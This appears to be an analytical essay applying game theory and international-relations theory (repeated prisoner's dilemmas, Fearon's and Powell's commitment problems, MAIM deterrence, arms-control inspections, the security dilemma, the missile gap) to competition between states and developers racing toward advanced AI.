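*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms, and the leader can keep the world safe until the follower catches up. With several followers, the leader's restraint would last only until the closest one caught up, which might take just weeks in a crowded field. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, provided that all of them are sane and see every stop immediately. It might not hold if even one developer would never stop.

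Both papers also assume that the firms know the hazard. If A put it at 0.08 and B at 0.12 in the worked example, their estimates would fall on opposite sides of the lower cutoff, and A would prefer a joint race. Pacing also requires the firms to agree on where the safety line is, which may be harder than agreeing that AI is dangerous. If B sincerely thinks safety research has moved the line, A may see B's next model as cheating. Under a grim trigger, one such misunderstanding would start a permanent race. A brief punishment followed by a return to restraint would let pacing survive more mistakes but would deter cheating less.

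The most important assumption seems to be that nobody ever wins. Profits rise and fall smoothly with each firm's position, and a firm that falls behind can always retaliate later. It could not do so against a rival with a decisive advantage. Tan assumed that the first to deploy takes the prize and reached the opposite conclusion, that a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter racing.

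## Does cooperation break down as a decisive final stage approaches?

Retaliation deters cheating only if there is a later round. Suppose A and B know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. In round ten, racing cannot be punished, so both race. They also race in round nine, because each knows the other will race in round ten regardless. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. A and B each get 2 per round instead of 3, even though both are right about the payoffs, the end date and the other's rationality.

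The first AI system able to dominate all others would create a last round of this kind, because whoever controlled it could stop rivals from retaliating. A developer about to build such a system would therefore have little reason to fear rivals' response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no lead is likely to be decisive. If they are right, rivals could still retaliate after AGI arrived, so its arrival would not be the last round.

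### A last round that could come at any time

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so in the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' game, it arrives in any given round with probability 1 − p. When it does, the countries receive their payoffs from the one-shot game and play ends. Until then, each country earns an interim return from ordinary AI in every round. Each gets C if both hold back and D if both race. If only one races, it gets F and the other gets E.

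In the simplest case, each country chooses a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. On average there are p/(1 − p) rounds of interim returns before that happens. Against a restrained rival, racing gains g − c when AGI arrives, but gives up C − F in each interim round. Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium only if

((1 − p)/p)(g − c) < C − F.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where g is 1.6 and c is 1, racing gains 0.6 at the final stage. We can assume that restraint earns 0.1 more than racing in each interim round, though this figure is illustrative and not RAND's. If the final stage has a 5 percent chance of arriving each round, the countries can expect 19 interim rounds, in which restraint earns a total of 1.9 more, enough to outweigh the 0.6. Racing becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds one in seven. At 20 percent, for example, the countries can expect only four interim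 rounds, in which restraint earns a total of 0.4 more.

This example needs restraint to pay better than racing in the meantime, which seems doubtful for companies whose customers want the most capable model. But countries that can retaliate need no such advantage. Abraham and colleagues also consider a grim trigger, under which both countries race for good once either has raced. If interim returns are the same whatever anyone does, their condition for restraint reduces to

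(1 − p)g < c.

Cheating improves a country's chance of being first only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. But it brings on the shared loss whenever AGI arrives, because both countries race from then on. With g at 1.6 and c at 1, restraint can hold until the chance of AGI arriving in a given round passes 62.5 percent. A round is the time a rival takes to notice and respond, so faster detection shortens the round and makes AGI less likely to arrive within it.

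Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of arrival but acknowledge that it may change as technology advances. If both countries expect it to rise above 62.5 percent and stay there, they know they will race once it does. Restraint before then has no effect on what happens later, so backward induction leads them to race from the start.

Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example of how expectations about later rounds affect cooperation. Two players get 2 each in every round if they cooperate and nothing if both defect. The chance of another round starts high and falls toward one half, without ever reaching it. If a lone defector gets 5, the players never cooperate, however slowly the chance falls. If a lone defector gets 4, they can cooperate from the beginning if the chance falls slowly enough. When the chance is close to one half, the later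 rounds of cooperation are worth about 2 in total. That is enough to deter a player who would gain an extra 2 by defecting, but not one who would gain an extra 3.

### When the breakdown does not follow

An uncertain end date can therefore protect cooperation, as long as the end never becomes too likely. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible in equilibrium. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2004) compared laboratory games that ended at random with games of fixed length and found that the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunism.

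Doubt about a rival's character can also help sustain cooperation. To illustrate, suppose each side gets 4 points in a round for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. A thinks there is a 5 percent chance that B is a committed cooperator, who will hold back until A races, and a 95 percent chance that B will race from the start. If B races, A loses 2 points by holding back in the first round. If B is committed, A gains one point for every round after the first by holding back until the last round instead of racing from the start. A therefore does better by holding back at first if the game has at least 40 rounds. A self-interested B can work this out too, and has reason to hold back so that A continues to think B may be committed.

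Kreps and colleagues showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that incomplete information about players' options, motives or behaviour can explain cooperation in a game with a known end. Benoît and Krishna add that the uncertainty need only concern how players will behave near the end. Complete information does harm here, because two developers who were certain that they were both purely self-interested would lose this reason for restraint.

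The argument is weaker when a single betrayal could be disastrous. If A lost 100 instead of 2 by trusting the wrong rival, the game would need to last more than 1,900 rounds for a 5 percent chance that the rival is trustworthy to justify holding back.

Backward induction also fails if the final stage has more than one equilibrium. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a version of the folk theorem for games with a fixed number of rounds. Their later paper explains that the result holds if each player does better in one equilibrium of the final stage than in another, because the players can then threaten to switch to the worse one.

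For example, suppose ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma lead to a final choice about AGI, with a shared loss of 2. (This example is not Benoit and Krishna's.) The final choice is an assurance game, which gives each country 6 for joint restraint and 4 for a joint race. Both countries plan to hold back throughout, but to race in the final stage if either has raced before. A country that cheats in round ten gains 1 but then loses 2 in the final stage, so neither cheats. It would lose even more by cheating earlier, so joint restraint can last to the end.

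The threat in this example has size c, because each country is worse off by c if both race than if both hold back. A more dangerous final stage therefore makes cheating easier to deter. If c were only 1, the final stage would be a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would race in it whatever had happened before, so neither could deter earlier cheating by threatening to race.

This solution still depends on trust. If the shared loss is 2, each country must be 80 percent sure that the other will hold back in the final stage before it does so itself. The threat of punishment is also not fully convincing, because a country that has been cheated can punish the cheat only by accepting the danger of a joint race, and it might prefer to forgive.

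The approach of AGI can even strengthen restraint when the shared loss exceeds the gain from racing. An example is the version of RAND's game in which each country keeps to one pace and c is 2, modified so that racing alone earns 0.1 more than restraint in each interim round. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium only if the chance of AGI arriving is above one in five. As AGI gets closer, the danger starts to matter more than the interim profits from racing. Whether a decisive final stage undermines restraint therefore depends on whether the rivals see that stage as a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

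### How people play when they know the end is coming

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 German students each played 25 ten-round games, changing opponents after each one. In each round, two cooperators earned 60 pfennigs each and two defectors earned 10 each. A lone defector earned 145 while the other player lost 50. The students could not talk to each other.

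The students in Selten and Stoecker's experiment learned to cooperate, although backward induction predicts that nobody would. In 96 percent of the last five games, both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds, and once either defected, neither cooperated again. As the students gained experience, they planned to defect earlier, on average in round 9.2 in the 13th game and round 7.4 in the 25th. Selten and Stoecker suggest that a student whose opponent defected first tends to plan an earlier defection in the next game. The researchers could not tell whether cooperation would eventually have disappeared. Three students planned to cooperate to the end on principle.

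Other experiments seemed to show that people defect later with experience. To find out why, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. They found that people learn to cooperate until a particular round, as long as the other player does, and then defect. Early defections become less common, which can raise overall cooperation for a while, but the round in which people plan to defect gradually moves earlier.

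In the new experiment, people played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds, with either a weak or a strong temptation to defect. The table includes the required trust, calculated from the paper's formula. Required trust is how sure a player must be that the other will start by cooperating and continue as long as the player does, rather than always defect.

| Game | Required trust | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperation in the last round, games 16–30 |
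|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, strong temptation | 100 percent | 29 percent | 20 percent | 3 percent |
| 8 rounds, strong temptation | 41 percent | 49 percent | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 4 rounds, weak temptation | 41 percent | 49 percent | 45 percent | 4 percent |
| 8 rounds, weak temptation | 19 percent | 80 percent | 88 percent | 3 percent |

Experienced players almost never cooperated in the last round, but their cooperation in the first round depended heavily on the game. The two games that required the same level of trust began with similar levels of cooperation, although one was twice as long. Embrey and colleagues conclude that a longer game encourages cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, not because people struggle to reason back through more rounds.

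In the eight-round game with weak temptation, cooperation typically broke down about one round earlier with every ten games played. To see where this would lead, Embrey and colleagues simulated up to 1,000 games, using a model of how each player learned. First-round cooperation in the same version of the game could stay above 80 percent even after long experience, though it was still declining. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. Removing the most cooperative players from the simulations made cooperation break down faster, but the effect seemed limited, so committed cooperators probably explain only part of the result.

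AI developers will not get 25 attempts at reaching AGI, so they may resemble the less experienced players. Those players often failed to establish cooperation, but when they did, it tended to last until closer to the end than it did among experienced players. Two differences from the experiments could make developers race sooner. The last round was worth no more than any other, whereas a decisive final stage of AI development could be worth more than everything before it. Progress in AI also accumulates, so a developer that expects a race at the end has reason to start early.

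### Would developers recognise the last stage?

The players in these experiments could count the rounds. AI developers may not recognise the last stage when they reach it, because a system that can dominate all others might at first look like one more improvement. They may also disagree about how close such a system is.

That uncertainty could help preserve restraint, but people may act on a guess about when the end will come. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) suggest that even when a game ends at random, some players try to defect in the round they think will be the last. If developers do the same, a race could start as soon as one of them thinks the end is near, even if the others think it is years away.

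Inspections could reduce such mistakes, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects them to work better during development than at the end. If inspections show that no rival is close to deploying AGI, the leader can spend more time on safety. But a laggard that learns the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything, which Tan calls "breakout" instability. The laggard must have a system it can deploy, so the danger should be greatest when the race is close.

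Inspections might also reveal to everyone that the last stage has begun, removing the uncertainty that had sustained restraint. That would be harmful in a prisoner's dilemma, but inspections could be useful in an assurance game because each developer could see that the other was still holding back.

Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. In RAND's one-shot game, sharing can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If it does the same in the final stage, joint restraint can be an equilibrium even if everyone knows that no other stage will follow.

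## Can shifting power cause conflict even when nothing is hidden?

Whoever promises to share the prize of an AI race would have to keep that promise after winning, when nobody may be able to enforce it. Political scientists have studied the same problem as a cause of war.

### Why war is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War kills people and destroys wealth, so two states that agree on how a war would probably end should be able to divide what they dispute along the same lines and avoid those losses.

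In Fearon's example, two states are bargaining over $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that leaves each with at least $31. Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range. An uneven balance of power moves the range but does not remove it. If one state had a 70 percent chance of winning, both would gain from any split that gave it between $51 and $89. A more destructive war makes the range wider, because both states lose more by fighting.

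Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might still fight. They may conceal their strength or resolve and bluff about it. Or, even when neither has anything to hide, they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

Fearon was less convinced that states fight over things they can't divide, such as a throne. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that these disputes are commitment problems too. The two sides could draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them, but the loser might fight anyway. Rivals who think that only one of them can dominate the world with AI face the same problem.

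### When power is about to shift

Suppose two states divide $100 a year, and each values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. All the payments together are then worth $1,000. A war would decide who gets everything from now on, but would destroy a fifth of it. One state is rising. It has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and will have an 80 percent chance from next year on. (The numbers are illustrative, but the set-up is Powell's.)

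For the declining state, war now is worth 70 percent of $800, or $560. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer it this year is the whole $100. From next year, the rising state could get the equivalent of $64 a year by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and the declining state will be left with $36 a year. The declining state attacks because waiting is worth $424, less than the $560 it expects from war now.

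Both states would have been better off with a permanent split of $65 a year for the declining state and $35 for the rising one. The split would have been worth $650 and $350 to them, compared with $560 and $240 from war. Both know this, but they also know that the rising state will have no reason to accept $35 next year.

Powell's general condition for a breakdown compares the shift in power with the savings from peace. Let M₁ be what the rising state can secure by fighting, M₂ what the declining state can secure, T the value of everything there is to divide (B in the paper), and δ the value of next year's dollar today. Fighting follows if

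δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > T − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

In the example, the left side is $576 − $240, or $336. The right side is $1,000 − $800, or $200, which is what the two would save by not fighting now. The next table shows what happens if the shift is smaller or slower.

| The rising state's chance of winning | War now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 30 to 50 percent next year | $560 | $640 |
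| Rises from 30 to 80 percent next year | $560 | $424 |
| Rises from 30 to 80 percent over five years | $560 | $622 |

The slow shift leads to the same final balance of power as the fast one, but the rising state has five years to make concessions. It can let its rival have the full $100 each year until its own strength has peaked, and it gains by avoiding a war it would probably lose.

Patience makes war more likely here, even though it helps sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A patient state cares more about the years after power has shifted against it. For extremely patient states, Powell's condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the share of value that war destroys. In the example, a shift of 25 percentage points would then be enough to cause war, instead of about 31.

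Fearon points out that the two states' agreement about their relative power partly causes the war. He adds that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power for this reason. Russia might have wished to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that later. Fearon doubts that this was enough to cause the First World War by itself, though it made Germany more willing to risk war.

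### A lead that nobody can reverse

A decisive advantage in AI would be an extreme case of such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's argument, notes that other countries could no longer punish a state with such an advantage for breaking its earlier promises. If they could be sure that the winner would share the wealth and leave them alone, letting it win would be far better than risking nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any lead would be decisive, but according to the post, a country that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that a leader could use a large lead gained through automated research to interfere with rivals' projects.

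In the example above, suppose the rising state will be able to take everything from next year on without a fight. Waiting is then worth only this year's $100 to the declining state, so war is worth more if it has better than a one-in-eight chance of winning. Nuclear weapons could still prevent an open attack, because a war that destroyed nine tenths of everything would not be worth fighting even if victory were certain. Sabotage is more tempting, since a covert operation with an even chance of stopping the rival's project and preserving an equal split would be worth about $250, minus its cost.

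Agreeing that AI is dangerous does not remove a state's temptation to stop its rival's project, and may add to it. Stopping the project removes the risk that it will cause a catastrophe as well as the risk that the rival will use it to dominate.

The threat of retaliation cannot sustain an agreement to hold back if one successful violation would give the violator a permanent lead. Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot, however many times they expect to meet, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

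An advantage to striking first can also remove the bargaining range. In Fearon's $100 dispute, if whichever state attacks first has a 75 percent chance of winning, attacking first is worth $55 to either one. No division of $100 can give both states $55. AI could create this situation if the first large cyberattack on a rival's data centers also crippled the rival's ability to respond.

Powell also describes how the cost of deterrence can motivate war without any shift in power. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. If each side in a race had to spend enormous sums just to keep level, attacking could look cheaper than continuing.

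In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, because the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks, while the attacker can't rehearse the strike under real conditions. If he is right and both sides know it, the case for a preventive attack is much weaker. But a state can lose a great deal of bargaining power without losing its nuclear deterrent, and under Fearon's 1995 theory that loss can be reason enough to fight.

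### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed to make the temptation to sabotage a source of stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, states would rely on covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on AI facilities as a last resort. These threats are supposed to take fewer resources and be less likely to fail than trying to win a race. If every state understands this, none makes the bid, so no rival has to carry out the threat.

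A threat to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival's data centers is in one respect more believable than a threat of nuclear retaliation. A state would have to retaliate after it had already lost what it was trying to protect, but it could carry out sabotage early enough to protect its position. A state facing a large enough shift in power would therefore want to go through with the sabotage, though fear of how the rival would respond may stop it.

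Another objection to MAIM is that it depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better surveillance and security could make projects very hard to sabotage covertly. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. Companies and governments have good reasons to improve that security, since it also keeps thieves and terrorists away from dangerous models.

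Deterrence also requires that a state can expect to be left alone if it doesn't bid for dominance. That may be hard to guarantee when attacks are deniable. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that threats of punishment lose their force when the victim cannot tell who attacked. Each state might then sabotage its rival even if the rival was not bidding for dominance.

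In Root's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China sabotage each other even though mutual cooperation would bring them the highest economic growth. MAIM assumes that states sabotage only in response to a bid for dominance, but in Root's game neither state has any reason to wait for one.

In Root's model, repeated play makes the competition worse, as do wonder weapons and preemptive strikes. This is surprising, since repetition often helps in a prisoner's dilemma. The gunslingers' problem may explain it, because a breakthrough by one side could end the other's ability to retaliate. Even if accumulating risks such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI made cooperation possible, each state would still need a way to tell whether the other was cooperating.

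In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. I think MAIM is more plausible as a description of what frightened states might do than as a system they could rely on, because it gives so little assurance to a state that holds back.

### Why inspections are hard to agree on

Countries have more control over whether they train a more powerful AI system than over how fast their populations or economies grow. They can therefore negotiate over the resulting shift in power, provided each can check what the other is doing.

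States have rarely agreed to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the risk that inspectors may learn things that would help their own side win a war. They observe that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain the rarity, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. An agreement has to allow enough inspection to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack.

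Suppose a state will not cheat if inspectors have at least a 60 percent chance of catching it. If inspectors could reach an 80 percent chance before learning enough to make an attack worthwhile, any level of inspection that gave them a 60 to 80 percent chance would support a deal. But if important military secrets lay close to what they were inspecting, they might learn that much by the time they had a 50 percent chance, and no level of inspection could deter cheating without making an attack worthwhile.

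Iraq shows how this can lead to war even when a state has stopped doing what its rival fears. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which their spies could count without inspections.

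Coe and Vaynman also reach a more hopeful conclusion for AI, which is that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, even if cheating could quickly bring a decisive new capability. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would get no further before its rival noticed than it would have got without a deal. The prospect of an irreversible lead therefore does not by itself rule out an agreement. But their model assumes that a state makes only modest progress before its rival can react, and a sudden jump in capability during a single training run might leave the rival no time to react.

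Some limits on AI would be easier to check than others. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that a state can estimate the capacity of a rival's data centers from satellite images and public information, but can't tell which algorithms are running inside. A limit on total computing power would thus be easier to check, like the limits on warships. A limit on how capable a model could become would need much closer inspection, from which a rival might also learn how the model worked and how to steal or disable it. A state that expected its rivals to practise MAIM would have particular reason to keep inspectors out.

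Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to be distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running on different hardware. This could make military uses easier to regulate, but it would not stop a civilian laboratory from building superintelligence.

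Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at sites run by civilian companies, in countries where much is already public. If that is right, states would find it easier to agree on AI inspections before their armed forces start using the same data centers. Equipment that reported only whether a training run had exceeded an agreed size would also help, as long as both sides trusted it.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

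A rising state can reduce the incentive to attack it by giving up some sources of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain too. The leader in an AI race could similarly share knowledge with its rivals.

*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, compares its exchange of knowledge for restraint to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries receive help with civilian nuclear energy in return for promising not to build nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build them, but only nine have. Critics worry that civilian help has also spread weapons technology.

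Paying the laggard money would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was so far ahead that the laggard could no longer catch up. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. The bargain can therefore survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

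When everyday AI advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When those advances bring more benefit and being first to transformative AI matters greatly, the leader makes a deal only if the laggard is close enough to force one.

The laggard's threat to resume the race is useful only until the leader reaches its goal. A laggard that expected the leader to dominate it after that would want protection that lasted longer.

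### What could make a promise credible?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests lie detection as one remedy. If AI made it reliable, leaders could prove that they meant to keep a treaty. That would help against deceit, but nobody is lying in Fearon's model. A leader could sincerely promise restraint today and still have strong reason to break the promise after winning, or a successor could break it.

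The post also suggests building AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. This would address the underlying problem, because it would limit what the winner could do as well as what it intended. But rivals would have to verify that the refusal was genuine and that the owner could not remove it by retraining the system. To do so, they might need to examine the system so closely that they could copy it.

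The weaker side can also protect itself without relying on a promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In Powell's terms, such measures make the shift in power smaller. They could also help with a second commitment problem that Fearon found. The declining side cannot commit to fighting later rather than giving in to growing demands. If it could, its rival would gain less from becoming stronger, and the declining side would have no need to attack now. Nuclear forces that could survive an attack by a superintelligent adversary would make that commitment more believable, though a state would still have to be willing to risk its own destruction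 over demands well short of conquest.

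## How much of an AI race comes from misreading the rival?

Shifting power can lead to conflict between governments that understand each other perfectly, but real governments often don't. They may think a state wants to dominate when it only wants to be safe, or think it harmless when it wants to dominate. In a 1976 book, the political scientist Robert Jervis described how either mistake can end in war. A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares the two mistakes.

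### Two mistakes with opposite cures

In the spiral model, two states have only minor differences. One threatens the other or builds up its arms, expecting the other to back down. The second state instead becomes frightened or angry and builds up too, so the first concludes that it was too mild and threatens more. Both would be safer if they understood each other's fears, so the solution is to conciliate.

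In the deterrence model, one state really does want to gain at the other's expense, and the other should stand firm. If it tries to satisfy the aggressor with concessions, the aggressor learns that threats work and makes more of them. The aggressor may also stop believing the other state's warnings, go too far and start a war it didn't expect.

If the United States slowed its AI development to reassure China, it would calm a frightened rival but encourage an ambitious one. Speeding up to deter an ambitious rival would make a frightened one more afraid.

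The handout suggests some ways to choose between them. A state that knows it is the aggressor will assume that others know it too, and so will see any concession as weakness. Conciliation is safer with a state that behaves aggressively but sincerely thinks it is defending itself, which might describe a government that seeks dominance in AI for its own protection. Conciliation is more dangerous when the concession makes the other side stronger. Selling advanced chips would do that, so it is a riskier way to reassure a rival than agreeing to a joint pause.

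### The security dilemma

States can frighten each other without making any mistake. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined the dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to become safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy capable of that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, likewise treats the security dilemma as a source of spirals in which states understand what they are doing. Better understanding alone would not end such a spiral.

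Mistakes make the dilemma worse. Leaders may not see that their weapons alarm others, or may assume that others know the weapons are defensive. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection proved that the Soviets were planning aggression. An American who thinks only tyrants need to worry about a democracy building AGI first reasons the same way.

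Leaders can also forget that joint restraint is possible. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compares what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but never mentions the possibility that neither would. It concludes that Britain should build.

The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether anyone can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

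| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look the same | States that want only security behave like aggressors | States may all be able to feel secure, if they are careful |
| Preparations look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may succeed | States have little reason to fear one another |

Before the First World War, European leaders thought attack had a large advantage, so each wanted to move first in a crisis. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Jervis thinks Europe would have been in the safest of the four situations if its leaders had understood their own weapons. But he also argues that ignorance helped in the 1950s, when both superpowers relied on bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could destroy. If they had realised this, they would have been under more pressure to strike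 first.

Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart. The same data center can train a model to repair weaknesses in a country's own software or to exploit those in a rival's, and one model may be able to do both. Jervis's example of a weapon that reassures a rival is the submarine-launched missile of his day. It could destroy cities in retaliation, but it was probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and was of little use for hunting other submarines. Each side could therefore build more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Secure software and better-protected nuclear forces might also reassure rivals, because they make AI attacks less useful without making anyone better at attacking.

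Whether attack has the advantage depends largely on whether a lead in AI would be decisive. If superintelligence could disarm every rival, the world would be in the most dangerous of the four situations. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces could survive it, defence would keep the advantage where it matters most. A false belief that a small lead will be decisive could therefore do the same damage as the false belief that attack had the advantage did in 1914.

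### Can a state prove that it only wants security?

A promise of restraint may prove little, so rivals have reason to look instead at actions that carry risk. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's model. Each state knows its own type, security seeker or hostile, but not its rival's. Both types get 0 if neither state cooperates and −1 for cooperating alone. A security seeker gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a rival that cooperates, while a hostile state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits its rival. The first-round payoffs are multiplied by α, so a low α means little is at stake in that round.

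Let t be the chance that a rival is a security seeker. Hostile states always exploit in the last round, so a security seeker cooperates then only if t is above one half. Suppose t starts at one third. Given the payoffs, security seekers will risk cooperating in the first round if α is below 2. Hostile states will pretend to be peaceful if α is below two thirds, because they then give up little for the chance to exploit a trusting rival later. If α is between two thirds and 2, only security seekers cooperate in the first round, so a single cooperative act shows that a state is a security seeker.

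In general, when trust t is below one half, α must be between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). A suitable α therefore exists however low trust is, which is Kydd's most hopeful conclusion. But at 10 percent trust, α has to be between 0.20 and 0.25, so rivals who distrust each other that much would need to choose the stakes almost exactly.

Real signals are also less clear. Suppose the United States thinks there is a one in three chance that China seeks only security, and China then invites inspectors into its largest data centers. (The numbers are illustrative.) If a security-seeking China would do this with 80 percent probability and a hostile one with 20 percent, the chance that China is a security seeker becomes

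(1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 67 percent,

which is enough for cooperation. If a hostile China would do it with 60 percent probability, trust rises only to 40 percent. And if China refuses, trust falls to 11 percent in the first case, even if China refused only because it feared that the inspectors would steal its models.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. Raising the first-round stakes made cooperation a better signal, as Kydd predicted. Security seekers made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and almost 85 percent at the highest. But low trust was much harder to overcome than the theory implies. When trust started at one third, pairs of security seekers still failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at the intermediate stakes that should have suited them best.

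AI adds a difficulty. If the final stage is decisive, the second round is worth so much that hardly any earlier gesture could reach two thirds of its value. A hostile state might accept years of restraint to be trusted at the end.

Close monitoring doesn't stop rivals from misreading each other. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which a state that strictly rewards cooperation and punishes defection gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals less about them. If the threat of quick retaliation holds two AI developers to a safe pace, their restraint would therefore be poor evidence of what either will do once retaliation is no longer possible.

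### An error that can be measured

The American fear of a "missile gap" is a rare case in which we can compare what one side believed about its rival's arsenal with what the rival had. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States.

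The US State Department's Office of the Historian has published the main intelligence estimates, including *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959) and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The June 1961 figure comes from a memorandum in the office's collection, and the memorandum's writer already thought the figure was too high.

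| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| 1959, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| 1959, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |

Even the lowest of these figures for 1961 was probably too high. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the Soviet total at four missiles, so the 1959 majority had overestimated it by a factor of at least 35. The first Soviet ICBM was too unwieldy to be a good weapon, and the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational site, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study published by the CIA. The missile gap favoured the United States by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

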